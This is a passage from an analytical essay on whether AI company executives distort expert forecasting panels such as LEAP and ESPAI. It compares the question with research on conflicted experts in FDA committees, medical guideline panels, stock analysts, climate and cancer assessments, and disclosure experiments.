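LEAP's members do read what companies publish. Besides Hassabis's claim about a Millennium Prize Problem, which one panelist called "the elephant in the room", they cited an announcement about GPT-5's mathematical abilities, apparently by a researcher at OpenAI. Panelists who expected AI to use a lot of electricity often pointed to the spending plans that AI companies had announced. (Outsiders with the opposite view have an audience on the panel too. One of the panelists who gave a low forecast for the Millennium Prize cited the president of the institute that awards it, who thought AI was very far from contributing anything serious.)

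If a company's claim raises everybody's forecast by two points, it raises the median by two points, about as much as 12 executives could by joining the panel. Shared sources also make a large panel less reliable than its size suggests. Suppose the errors of any two panelists have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of *N* such people is then only as reliable as the average of

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

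independent people. For 339 panelists and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about 10. The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration, but it shows how a panel can have hundreds of members and still make nearly the same mistake as one of them.

Murphy and colleagues give every participant the same background information and past data for each question, and concede that this makes the answers less independent. Excluding executives would not remove the influence of shared information, because a company's announcement can mislead a professor even if the person who made it is not on the panel.

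### When the panel decides what happened

On the few LEAP questions that panelists will settle themselves, membership affects the outcome as well as the forecast.

One of these questions is about AGI. In spring 2026 the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave 80 percent.

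The formula for the median also applies to this vote. If 20 of 339 panelists were ready to declare AGI at the first opportunity, the vote would pass once 47 percent of the others agreed. With 76 such panelists, it would pass once 36 percent of the others agreed, and on the panel of 12 with 4 executives, the threshold would be 25 percent. How much earlier the panel would declare AGI depends on how fast opinion shifts. If most experts came to agree within a year, the extra votes would make little difference, but if they argued over the definition for a decade, a small block could advance the official date by years. A block of skeptics who never agreed could delay it in the same way. LEAP's organizers have committed to running it for only about three years, so someone will have to choose who votes in 2050.

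The result of the scenario question is instead the share of panelists who choose each scenario in December 2030, with no threshold. Twenty people who would pick "rapid" regardless of what had happened could raise its share by at most 5.9 percentage points. The instructions describe the panel as 40 percent computer scientists, 10 percent economists, 15 percent industry and 35 percent policy specialists, and say that a panel of the same composition will be used if LEAP has changed significantly by then. That sets industry's share of the vote below its 22 percent share of the 339 experts, but doesn't limit how many of the industry panelists can be executives.

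Panelists play an even larger part in two other questions, one about AI's limitations and one about barriers to its adoption. They suggested the limitations and barriers in one round, then forecast in the next what share of the panel would consider each one serious in 2030.

#### The corrected wording

The institute's report of November 10, 2025, and a forum post announcing it described the 23 percent as a chance of rapid progress. Bouchard pointed out on November 14 that the question had asked for a share of panelists, and explained on November 20 that forecasting that Joe Biden will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean giving him a 55 percent chance of winning. The institute had corrected both texts by December 2.

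The blogger titotal, who had discussed the problem with the institute, then published a longer explanation that distinguishes three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it. The survey asked the third question, a footnote described the second, and the main text presented the answer as if it were to the first.

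Adapting titotal's example, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, and expects 90 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is

0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36 percent.

LEAP scores such answers by squared error, which rewards people for giving the expected value, so this expert should answer 36 percent. If LEAP used absolute error, the best answer would be 20 percent. Few people work this out during a survey, and titotal suspects that many answered a simpler question instead. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted doing so. We therefore can't convert the published 23 percent back into a probability.

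If the same expert learned that 20 of the 339 voters were executives who would choose "rapid" no matter what, the best answer would rise from 36 to about 40 percent, even though the expert's view of AI hadn't changed.

The institute asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a direct question impossible to score. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that the format is useful when a panelist is stubborn. If someone will call progress rapid whatever happens, researchers can still learn from asking that person what the other experts will say, and they can reward an accurate answer. This would be a good way to question an executive who feels bound to defend a public position. But titotal's objection applies here too, because one number can't separate what a person thinks about AI from what the person thinks about the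 panel. The suggested remedy is to ask directly how likely each scenario is, then add a question about the panel that can be scored.

Karger also complained that critics were exaggerating the importance of one question in a long report whose main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. That is a fair point about the report as a whole, though this was the question people were most likely to compare with executives' predictions.

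### If executives change nothing, why include them?

If 12 executives are too few to damage the median of a large panel, they are also too few to improve it much. Suppose they know from unreleased models that a milestone is two years away, while the rest of the panel expects it in about twenty. Their forecasts will move the median by a couple of percentiles, the same as if they had invented the date.

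Using a mean instead of a median would give more influence to both the executives' knowledge and their bias, because the formula uses only their numbers and can't separate the two. An organizer can't defend including executives by saying both that their knowledge improves the median and that they can't move it.

LEAP has mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, so a shift of one or two points toward faster progress would probably have made its forecasts more accurate. But a shift that small is a poor reason to recruit or exclude executives. On a panel of hundreds, the better reason to include them is that their reasoning might be useful. LEAP asks its members to explain their forecasts in writing, and a chief executive's account of why AI will master a benchmark by spring could be worth reading even if the forecast itself barely changes the panel's result. Organizers could also publish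 executives' answers separately or give more weight to people with good forecasting records.

On a panel of 12, four executives could raise the forecast probability that a Millennium Prize Problem will be solved by 2030 from 20 to 50 percent. That would make the forecast much more or much less accurate, depending on whether they were right. The organizer of such a small panel can't rely on the other members to outvote them, and has to judge whether the executives' knowledge outweighs their bias.

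## What happened when other fields restricted conflicted experts?

People in medicine, finance and environmental science have argued for decades over whether to restrict the role of experts with conflicts of interest. Researchers in these fields have found that some conflicts, especially close ties to a single company, are associated with biased judgments. They have rarely tested whether excluding conflicted experts led to better conclusions.

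### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside scientists whether to approve a drug, but makes the final decision itself. Many of these scientists have advised drug companies or own shares in them. The agency can recuse such members, keeping them out of the meeting, or grant waivers that let them take part.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined transcripts of 221 FDA panel meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but the agency rarely recused anyone. For the 76 meetings with a suitable yes-or-no vote on a specific drug, the researchers recounted the votes without the conflicted members. No result changed from favorable to unfavorable, or the reverse. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* that the agency's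 supporters praised this as proof that its conflict rules were working, although leading critics of the agency had done the study.

The recount can't support a conclusion that strong. Thirty-four of the 76 votes were unanimous, and a typical meeting had about 13 voters, of whom perhaps three had a conflict. Removing three voters changes the outcome only if the others are almost evenly split. The recount also made the margin less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at 8. Part of that imbalance would appear even without bias, because removing any three members from a committee that backs a drug 12 to 0 cuts the margin by three.

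In 2005, conflicted members did change the outcome when an FDA committee voted on whether three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors should stay on the market. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favor of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues describe this meeting, but it fell outside the period they studied. They would have excluded it anyway because the FDA classified it as a meeting on a general topic.

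These results don't apply directly to AI surveys, because most survey questions don't depend on a majority or other voting threshold. Removing a few members usually doesn't change a committee's decision but occasionally reverses it, whereas removing a few executives from a large survey panel would usually shift the median slightly. The nearest AI equivalent is LEAP's question about whether a majority of its own panelists will agree that AGI exists.

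#### Ties to one company and ties to several

Lurie and colleagues also compared how individual members voted when the vote was not unanimous. Members with any conflict were about 10 percent more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. Oddly, this came from members with ties to the drug's competitors, who were 20 percent more likely to support it. Members with ties to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, were estimated to be less likely to support it, but that estimate was based on only 11 meetings and was compatible with a large effect in either direction. The researchers suggested that the FDA might already have screened out the worst sponsor conflicts. They also suggested that people with any industry tie might already view industry favorably, which would be a selection effect.

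Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analyzed far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor as members with no ties. If 60 percent of members without ties would vote for a drug, about 69 percent of members tied only to the sponsor would. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would raise the share to about 88 percent. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors didn't vote detectably differently from members with no ties.

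Votes also varied with the kind of tie. According to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, a Milbank Quarterly press release on the study, ties associated with more favorable votes included owning shares only in the sponsor and giving paid talks only for it. Members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors voted less favorably than members with no ties.

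None of this proves that the money changed anyone's vote. A scientist who already admires a company's research is more likely to join its advisory board, just as people who expect rapid progress are more likely to found AI companies. Still, one would expect this pattern if exclusive loyalty biases people more than general contact with an industry does, and few experts are as exclusively loyal to one company as an AI executive.

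The more reassuring result, about people with several ties, is harder to apply to AI. A drug's approval usually helps its sponsor and hurts the competitors, so a member with ties to both has opposing interests. On most questions about AI progress, the companies' interests don't conflict. A forecast that AGI will come early is good publicity for OpenAI, Google and Nvidia alike, so an investor in all three has three reasons to favor it. Opposing ties would cancel out only on narrower questions, such as which company will have the best model next year.

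Differences in the size of financial stakes also limit the comparison. At the time of Lurie's study, the FDA automatically excluded anyone who had invested more than $100,000 in an affected company, or more than 15 percent of their wealth. The votes in these studies therefore come mostly from people with modest stakes, such as a professor with a consulting contract. An AI chief executive would have far exceeded these limits. The sponsor's employees present their case at the meetings, and one industry representative may sit on the committee, but none of them votes. In medicine, the people most like AI executives have never had a vote, so these studies can't show how they would use one.

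### What changed after the FDA's limits

In 2007 Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant, and in 2012 it removed the cap. The US Government Accountability Office's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) cites two studies that found that waivers fell and associated the decline with the 2007 law. Waivers stayed rare after Congress removed the cap. From 2015 to 2024, the FDA granted them to at most about 4 percent of meeting participants in any year.

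*Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* reports that members with a conflict cast about a third of that committee's votes between 1996 and 2005. Their share fell to 7.8 percent from 2006 to 2010 and 6.5 percent from 2011 to 2015, then rose to 10.2 percent from 2016 to 2020. Organizers who want fewer conflicted experts can evidently find experts without conflicts. Lurie and colleagues had made the same point earlier, noting that 7 of the 16 committees they studied already kept their conflict rates at or below 20 percent.

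The FDA's limits, though, apply mainly to current interests. Hayes's *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* cites an analysis of 385 meetings held after the new law. It found few active conflicts, but at 27 percent of the meetings at least one voter had a past financial tie. A similar rule for AI surveys would exclude a sitting chief executive but admit one who resigned last month, who might still have the same shares and friends.

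Conflicts also persisted among people who don't vote. Members of the public may speak at FDA meetings, and drug companies sometimes pay for patients to travel there. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies of these committees and found mixed evidence on whether members' conflicts affect votes. The evidence on public speakers was much more consistent, and those with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favorable testimony. Several of the studies suggested that conflicts among members declined after 2007, but there was no similar trend among speakers. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) argues that the agency has also given too little attention to patient and consumer representatives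 on the committees, some of whom work with groups that drug companies fund.

AI executives excluded from a survey would be in much the same position as those speakers, because panelists would still hear their public forecasts.

Stricter rules may also deprive a committee of some knowledge. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, a legal research center, reports concerns inside and outside the FDA that strict limits on conflicted members could make the agency's decisions worse. The worry is reasonable, because scientists with industry ties tend to publish more and win more government research grants than those without. But the studies that counted conflicts and votes didn't measure whether committees with fewer conflicts gave better advice about which drugs were safe. Measuring this would be difficult because nobody learns what would have happened to patients if a committee had voted the other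 way. AI surveys are easier to check, because once a benchmark result is known, an organizer can score the panel's forecast with and without the executives.

### Panels that write medical guidelines

Doctors rely on guidelines on whom to treat and how, and the panels that write them have often had far closer ties to industry than FDA committees. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* reports that three companies that sold drugs for high blood pressure each had financial ties to 8 of the 11 members of the panel that created the diagnosis of "pre-hypertension". It also reports that Amgen, which sold a drug for anemia in kidney disease, had ties to 13 of the 17 members of a panel on that condition.

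In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, published eight standards for clinical guidelines. It asked the panels that write them to avoid members with conflicts of interest where possible. It accepted that some panels can't do their work without such members, for example when the relevant specialists earn much of their income from the treatment in question. In that case, conflicted members should be a minority, and the chair should have no conflict. The institute also wanted members to sell investments that the guideline could affect.

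American Medical News (2012) reported that fewer than half of guidelines met most of the institute's eight standards. Some of the eight concern reviewing evidence, so the figure doesn't show how many panels broke the limit on conflicts. The institute couldn't enforce its standards, and anyone who proposed similar ones for AI surveys couldn't enforce them either.

A minority limit would make little difference to a large AI survey such as LEAP, which would satisfy it even if all its industry members counted as conflicted. The limit would also permit four executives on a panel of 12, enough to change its forecasts a great deal. Guideline panels can discuss their differences and ask a conflicted member to defend a claim, with an unconflicted chair moderating. A questionnaire without discussion lacks these safeguards, so a sensible limit for small forecasting panels would be well below half.

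### Analysts and the companies their banks serve

Share analysts resemble AI forecasters more closely than drug committees do, because investors can check analysts' predictions. An investment bank earns fees for helping a company first sell shares to the public, and it may also employ an analyst who tells investors whether to buy those shares. The analyst may know the company unusually well from helping the bank examine it before the sale, but also has a reason to please it. An AI executive has a similar mix of knowledge and self-interest.

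Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, tested which mattered more. They found 214 buy recommendations for 391 companies that first sold shares in 1990 and 1991, all made within a year of the sale. Analysts at the bank that had led the sale made 112 of these, and analysts at other banks made 102. They compared each share's return with the average for companies of similar size.

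| Average return relative to companies of similar size | Bank that led the sale | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Three months from it | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| A year from it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The shares that the lead banks recommended did about 18 percentage points worse over the year than those recommended by others. They should have done better if inside knowledge had been the stronger influence. Their prices had also been falling before the recommendation, which is when a client would most want its bank's support.

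The best evidence of bias comes from comparisons within each bank. At 12 of the 14 major banks, recommendations of companies that other banks had brought to market did better than recommendations of the bank's own clients. Lack of skill can't explain that difference, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in 80. Researchers could make a similar comparison in AI by asking executives to forecast benchmark scores for their own company's next model and for a rival's. If they were accurate about the rival's model but too optimistic about their own, their stake or loyalty would be a likelier explanation than a general belief in fast progress.

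Michaely and Womack couldn't tell whether the analysts slanted their advice deliberately. An analyst who has spent months on a company may come to see it as special. The bank may also have won the business because it sincerely valued the company more highly than its competitors did. The researchers described the findings to 26 finance professionals and asked whether deliberate bias or this kind of selection explained them. Twenty-three chose deliberate bias, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. The bankers' answers are interesting as an admission, but they are only opinions about other people's motives.

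Investors seem to have only partly corrected for the bias. The smaller rise around the lead banks' recommendations suggests some skepticism, but the difference of 1.7 points could be due to chance, and the shares still did badly afterward. This is some evidence against the argument that readers can allow for an executive's optimism themselves, since professional investors had money at stake and knew which bank had sold the shares, yet apparently didn't discount its advice enough.

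#### Which forecasts were slanted

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, found a milder problem when listed companies sold more shares. Compared with other analysts, those whose banks helped underwrite the sale gave the companies better ratings and predicted long-term earnings growth that was 0.56 percentage points higher on average. But their earnings forecasts for the current year and the next weren't generally higher.

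That pattern fits what critics and defenders of AI executives have both said. Investors can check an earnings forecast for this year against the company's results within months, and a bad miss is embarrassing. A "buy" rating is vaguer, and a long-term growth forecast takes years to check. If AI executives behave similarly, their answers about next year's benchmark scores should be more trustworthy than their dates for AGI, as Todd also thinks. The parallel is imperfect because companies often give analysts guidance about near-term earnings, which leaves less room for optimism.

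Lin and McNichols also found that investors who followed the conflicted analysts' recommendations did no worse than those who followed other analysts'. Lin and McNichols measured returns until an analyst changed a recommendation or dropped the company, whereas Michaely and Womack measured them for a fixed period. Michaely and Womack's companies, unlike Lin and McNichols's, had just gone public. Outsiders know less about such companies, which leaves more room for both inside knowledge and exaggeration. Lin and McNichols suggest that the conflicted analysts' better access to information may have offset any bias in the sample they studied.

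Spindler's *Conflict or Credibility* (2006) goes further and argues that these conflicts were good for investors. Companies risk lawsuits if they make optimistic statements about themselves when selling shares, so a favorable report from the bank's analyst was a way to pass on good news that the company couldn't safely announce. AI companies may also know good news that they can't announce. But Michaely and Womack's results are hard to reconcile with Spindler's argument, at least for companies that had just gone public.

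These studies may understate how much conflicts matter because they compare the lead bank's analysts with analysts who aren't fully independent either. Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* that a bank with no business from a company today may hope to win some later. A professor who hopes for a job or a grant from an AI company is in a similar position.

US regulators responded to such conflicts by separating research from banking. In a 2003 settlement, ten large firms agreed to stop their bankers from influencing analysts' pay and coverage, but their analysts could still rate the banks' clients. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan et al., 2009) found that analysts were afterwards no more likely to be optimistic about their banks' clients than about other companies, although they were still reluctant to be pessimistic about them. Recommendations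 overall also became less informative. A survey organizer can't copy this remedy for AI executives, because the person forecasting the company's progress is also the person running it.

### Finance chiefs forecasting the stock market

Executives can also forecast badly when they have little to gain from a particular answer. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analyzes ten years of surveys in which US finance executives predicted the stock market's return over the coming year. The executives also gave a range that was meant to contain the actual return 80 percent of the time. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, it did so only 36 percent of the time.

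If the errors followed a bell curve around the best guess, the ranges were a little over a third as wide as they should have been. An equally overconfident AI executive who gave a two-year range for a milestone should have given a range of about five and a half years.

Giving ranges that are too narrow is a different fault from optimism. A conflict of interest is an unlikely cause, because finance chiefs can't do much for their companies by predicting the S&P 500 in a survey. The executives who were most overconfident about the market also tended to be overconfident about their own companies' prospects, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to subjects outside their expertise. But many other experts also give ranges that are too narrow, so the result isn't by itself a reason to exclude executives in particular.

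When organizers pool the forecasts into one distribution, ranges that are too narrow make the panel look more certain than it should. They don't affect a median of best guesses. LEAP already asks for low and high estimates, so the organizers can check for this problem after a few rounds.

### Rules for climate and cancer assessments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. It defines a conflict as a current interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A scientist with a conflict normally has to resolve it or step aside, though the panel can make an exception for someone whose contribution it can't replace. The policy treats a strongly held point of view as bias rather than a conflict, and the panel addresses bias by choosing a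 team of authors with a balance of views.

AI surveys could use the same distinction. A founder's shares are a conflict of interest, while the belief in fast progress that led the founder to start the company is a bias in the panel's sense, which is a reason to include people with other views rather than to exclude the founder.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change hasn't automatically barred authors who work in affected industries, and employees of ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco have served. Its authors have to base their text on published research, and outside reviewers comment on every draft, so many people have a chance to catch a slanted sentence. An executive's forecast of AGI, by contrast, may rest on results that nobody outside the company has seen, and survey organizers add it to the total without having anyone review it.

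The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, lets some experts with conflicts of interest take part in a limited role. Its working groups judge how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer. An expert who has important knowledge but also a real or apparent conflict may attend as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists join the discussions and may write some background text, such as a description of how people use a chemical. They may not chair a meeting, draft text about the cancer data or help decide the final classification.

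The agency also gives this role to people from outside industry. When it reviewed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, its invited specialist was Christopher Portier, a retired US government scientist who worked part-time for an environmental advocacy group. Applying the rule as evenly in an AI survey would mean considering the stakes of people who campaign about AI's dangers as well as those of executives.

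A specialist who loses their vote can still influence the result through discussion. Whether that matters depends on how persuasive the specialist is and how much the others already know. A survey without discussion could control this influence more easily, since its organizers decide what the other respondents read. Unlike a cancer classification, a forecast can also be scored for accuracy whether or not it counts toward the total.

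### When exclusion tilts a panel

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA research grants from serving on its advisory committees. He argued that people who received the agency's money couldn't advise it independently. The rule exempted state, local and tribal agencies that received grants.

Critics replied that the rule excluded many of the university researchers who knew most about pollution, while scientists employed by companies the EPA regulates could still serve. They saw it as a way to shift the committees toward industry in the name of ethics. Pruitt's argument had some merit, because a grant gives a scientist some reason to stay on good terms with the agency. But a research grant doesn't normally depend on whether the scientist recommends a strict limit on soot, and an employee of a power company has a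 more obvious interest in where that limit is set. In 2020 federal courts ruled that the agency hadn't adequately justified the change.

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on immunization. He wrote that most of them had received substantial funding from drug companies. According to reports cited by PharmaVoice, a trade publication, some estimates of conflicts across US health agencies may have been exaggerated. Kennedy chose the replacements, some of whom were known vaccine critics.

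In both cases, an official with strong views about the subject decided which conflicts counted. An AI survey's organizers could bias a panel without meaning to. They might bar people who own shares in AI companies, or people who take a salary from a foundation worried about AI, and either rule would mostly remove people who expect fast progress.

A rule that excludes only sitting chief executives is much narrower than the EPA's. The danger grows if organizers apply the same reasoning to all AI company employees.

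## How does a panel's membership affect whether it is believed?

Kennedy said in 2025 that he was replacing the whole vaccine committee to restore public confidence in vaccine science. His argument was about whether people believe a panel, not whether it is right. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had excellent records, yet they badly underestimated AI. Amodei had an obvious stake in his forecast about AI-written code, and at least one blogger expected to laugh at it, but most of the rise he predicted did happen at his own company.

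Organizers need their forecasts to be credible as well as accurate, since a forecast that nobody believes won't change anyone's plans. Including a few executives on a panel can affect its credibility very differently from its accuracy.

### Complaints about who answered ESPAI

In January 2024 many news outlets reported an ESPAI finding that half of the respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* then collected other researchers' objections, none of which concerned executives. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left FAccT and AIES, which she called the top venues for AI and ethics, out of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial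 Intelligence, had declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who expect disaster. Other critics distrusted the survey because some of its funders had ties to effective altruism.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers many criticisms of this kind in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the 2023 edition, her team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals, up from two in earlier editions, and 2,778 replied. She puts the response rate at 15 percent, which she considers typical or high for such a survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26 percent, but suggested that the expected rate for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people is around 10 percent. A larger recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4 percent.

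Grace also has some evidence that the people who replied didn't differ much from those who didn't. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people, and who presumably weren't drawn to the survey by a special interest in the danger.

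None of this answers Mitchell, whose point was that researchers in another field also know something about AI. Grace chose the six venues for their standing in machine learning. But leaving out those other researchers probably made little difference to the result. According to Grace, the 45th percentile of the answers was 5 percent, the same as the median. By the same arithmetic that limits executives' effect on a median, AI Impacts could have added about 280 ethics researchers who all answered below 5 percent without changing the median. At a 15 percent response rate, it would have had to invite about 1,850 of them. Inviting them might still have been worthwhile, because people in Mitchell's field would have had one less reason to dismiss the survey.

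Distrust can also make a survey less accurate, because people who distrust it may refuse to answer. The survey lost a skeptic when Dietterich declined. AI Impacts asked people who declined the 2024 edition why they had done so, and 2 of the 12 who replied said, among other reasons, that they disliked the likely consequences of such research. Twelve replies out of tens of thousands of invitations are very weak evidence, but a panel with famous executives on it could lose people in the same way. If 20 skeptical academics refused to join a panel that included Altman and Musk, their absence would shift the median far more than the two executives' answers would.

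In October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander cited the 2024 edition of ESPAI in reply to people who regard AI companies' warnings as a scheme to raise share prices or obtain favorable regulation (*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 2026). The survey had 1,580 respondents, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a comparable disaster. This is a good reply only because so many of the respondents were outsiders. The same answers from a survey full of executives wouldn't persuade anyone who already suspected executives of lying.

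### LEAP and the company leaders

Journalists presented LEAP largely as a check on the industry's claims. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* opens with predictions by Amodei, Musk and Altman, then reports the panel's forecasts of slower progress. According to a blog post by Wladawsky-Berger, The Economist's article on LEAP said that some of the grandest claims about AI may come "with at least one eye on marketing". The panel's organizers also contrast its forecasts with the industry's claims.

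That contrast would be much harder to draw if the leaders were on the panel. Adding Amodei, Musk and Altman to 339 experts would hardly change the median, but the story would be about disagreement among panelists, and readers might wonder how many of the others came from the industry (76 did). Gizmodo mentions that the researchers approached industry professionals, but its headline contrasts "Big Tech" with "the average expert" as if nobody belonged to both. AI company employees, as a group, also expect slower progress than the best-known chief executives do, which is arguably the more interesting result and would have made a more exact headline.

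The wish for a simple contrast between experts and industry leaders may also have helped an error persist. Gizmodo reported that the experts gave the leaders' timeline a 23 percent chance, a reading the Forecasting Research Institute later corrected. Wladawsky-Berger correctly describes the figure as a share of panelists when he summarizes the speed of AI progress, but he repeats the error a few paragraphs later when he compares the two groups.

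The panel made early errors on benchmarks despite its independence from the companies. Gizmodo's own article ended by noting that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI in the institute's earlier tournament. A reader who remembers that may think the panel underestimates AI progress because it has no executives, rather than take their absence as a sign of honesty.

### A warning signed by academics and company insiders

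On September 28, 2026, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) warned that AI systems able to do AI research might compress years of progress into months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent academic researchers in AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Another author, Dawn Song, is both a Berkeley professor and a vice president at Meta. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that all the authors wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper came from a program at the University of Cambridge.

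The list of authors was so mixed that journalists could choose whom to emphasize. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) mentioned the companies in its first sentence but called Hinton's participation noteworthy because he helped found the field and has warned about it for years. The Greek technology site InfoCom led with the insiders. Its article *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026) described senior researchers asking policymakers to examine how far their own companies had automated research, which makes the paper sound like testimony from people who have seen the problem. It also reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment, so the signatures didn't commit the employers to anything. In Romania, HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*,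 relaying a Guardian story, put the two "godfathers" of AI first and noted that the third, Yann LeCun, had not taken part.

In these reports, the company affiliations made the warning more newsworthy. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published 12 days before the paper, had argued that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Adding professors as authors wouldn't refute that argument, but critics would have to explain why people without shares in the companies agree.

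The professors' support is more useful when readers can see it separately from the executives', because in a joint paper they can't tell what Hinton would have written without Clark. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, separates the two in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* It advises readers to take insiders' predictions "with a grain of salt" because companies benefit from hype, then points out that Hinton and Bengio also think superintelligence could come within about five years.

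An academic's signature also doesn't make the underlying evidence independent of AI companies. Chan and colleagues rely partly on Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development with only high-level supervision, and on OpenAI's account of what its own systems can do. If those company reports are wrong, Hinton and Clark will both be wrong for the same reason.

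### What people do with a disclosed conflict

Experiments in other fields suggest that people aren't good at deciding how much to discount a result when they are told about the interests behind it. Readers may therefore misjudge a survey that includes executives, even if the organizer states their interests openly.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Each estimator received a suggestion from an adviser who had looked at the jar closely. Some advisers were paid more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. On average, the advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know about the payment, and about $24 if they did. The estimators who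 knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were slightly higher and less accurate than those of estimators who didn't know.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to cancel out the discount they expect, or they may feel that a warning gives them permission to be biased. Either could apply to an executive. But unlike an executive, the advisers in the experiment had no reputation to protect, and nobody would quote their suggestions back to them a year later. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found that having to disclose a conflict of interest often led advisers to avoid it when they could, but a sitting chief executive doesn't have that choice.

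Disclosure can also make people more likely to follow advice they trust less. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people were more likely to follow a conflicted adviser who had told them about the conflict, apparently because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The effect weakened when people decided in private or learned of the conflict from someone else. This pressure may therefore affect an official who meets the head of OpenAI in person, but it probably has little effect on someone reading a survey report alone.

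Professional audiences can make the opposite mistake. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funding source. The odds that a physician would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the funder was listed as a drug company rather than the government. The physicians could tell good trials from bad ones, but they discounted a company's rigorous trials about as much as its weak ones. If readers treated AI forecasts similarly, they would discount an executive's carefully reasoned forecast about next year's benchmarks as much as a vague remark about AGI.

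An experiment on research partnerships comes closer to the case of a mixed panel. For *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (2017), John Besley, Aaron McCright and colleagues described a food study to members of the public and varied which combination of a university, a government agency, an advocacy group and a food company was behind it. About three-quarters of participants said something negative when the company was involved, compared with fewer than a third when it wasn't. Adding more reputable partners did little to improve these reactions.

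This is a serious problem for the argument that a few executives do no harm among many other experts. They may barely change the median forecast, but one famous name might be enough to make readers suspicious of the other 338 panelists. However, an executive on a large panel controls only one answer, while a company that helps run a study can influence all of it. Readers who understood that difference might object less, though news stories seldom have room to explain it.

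### How much do people trust the leaders of AI companies?

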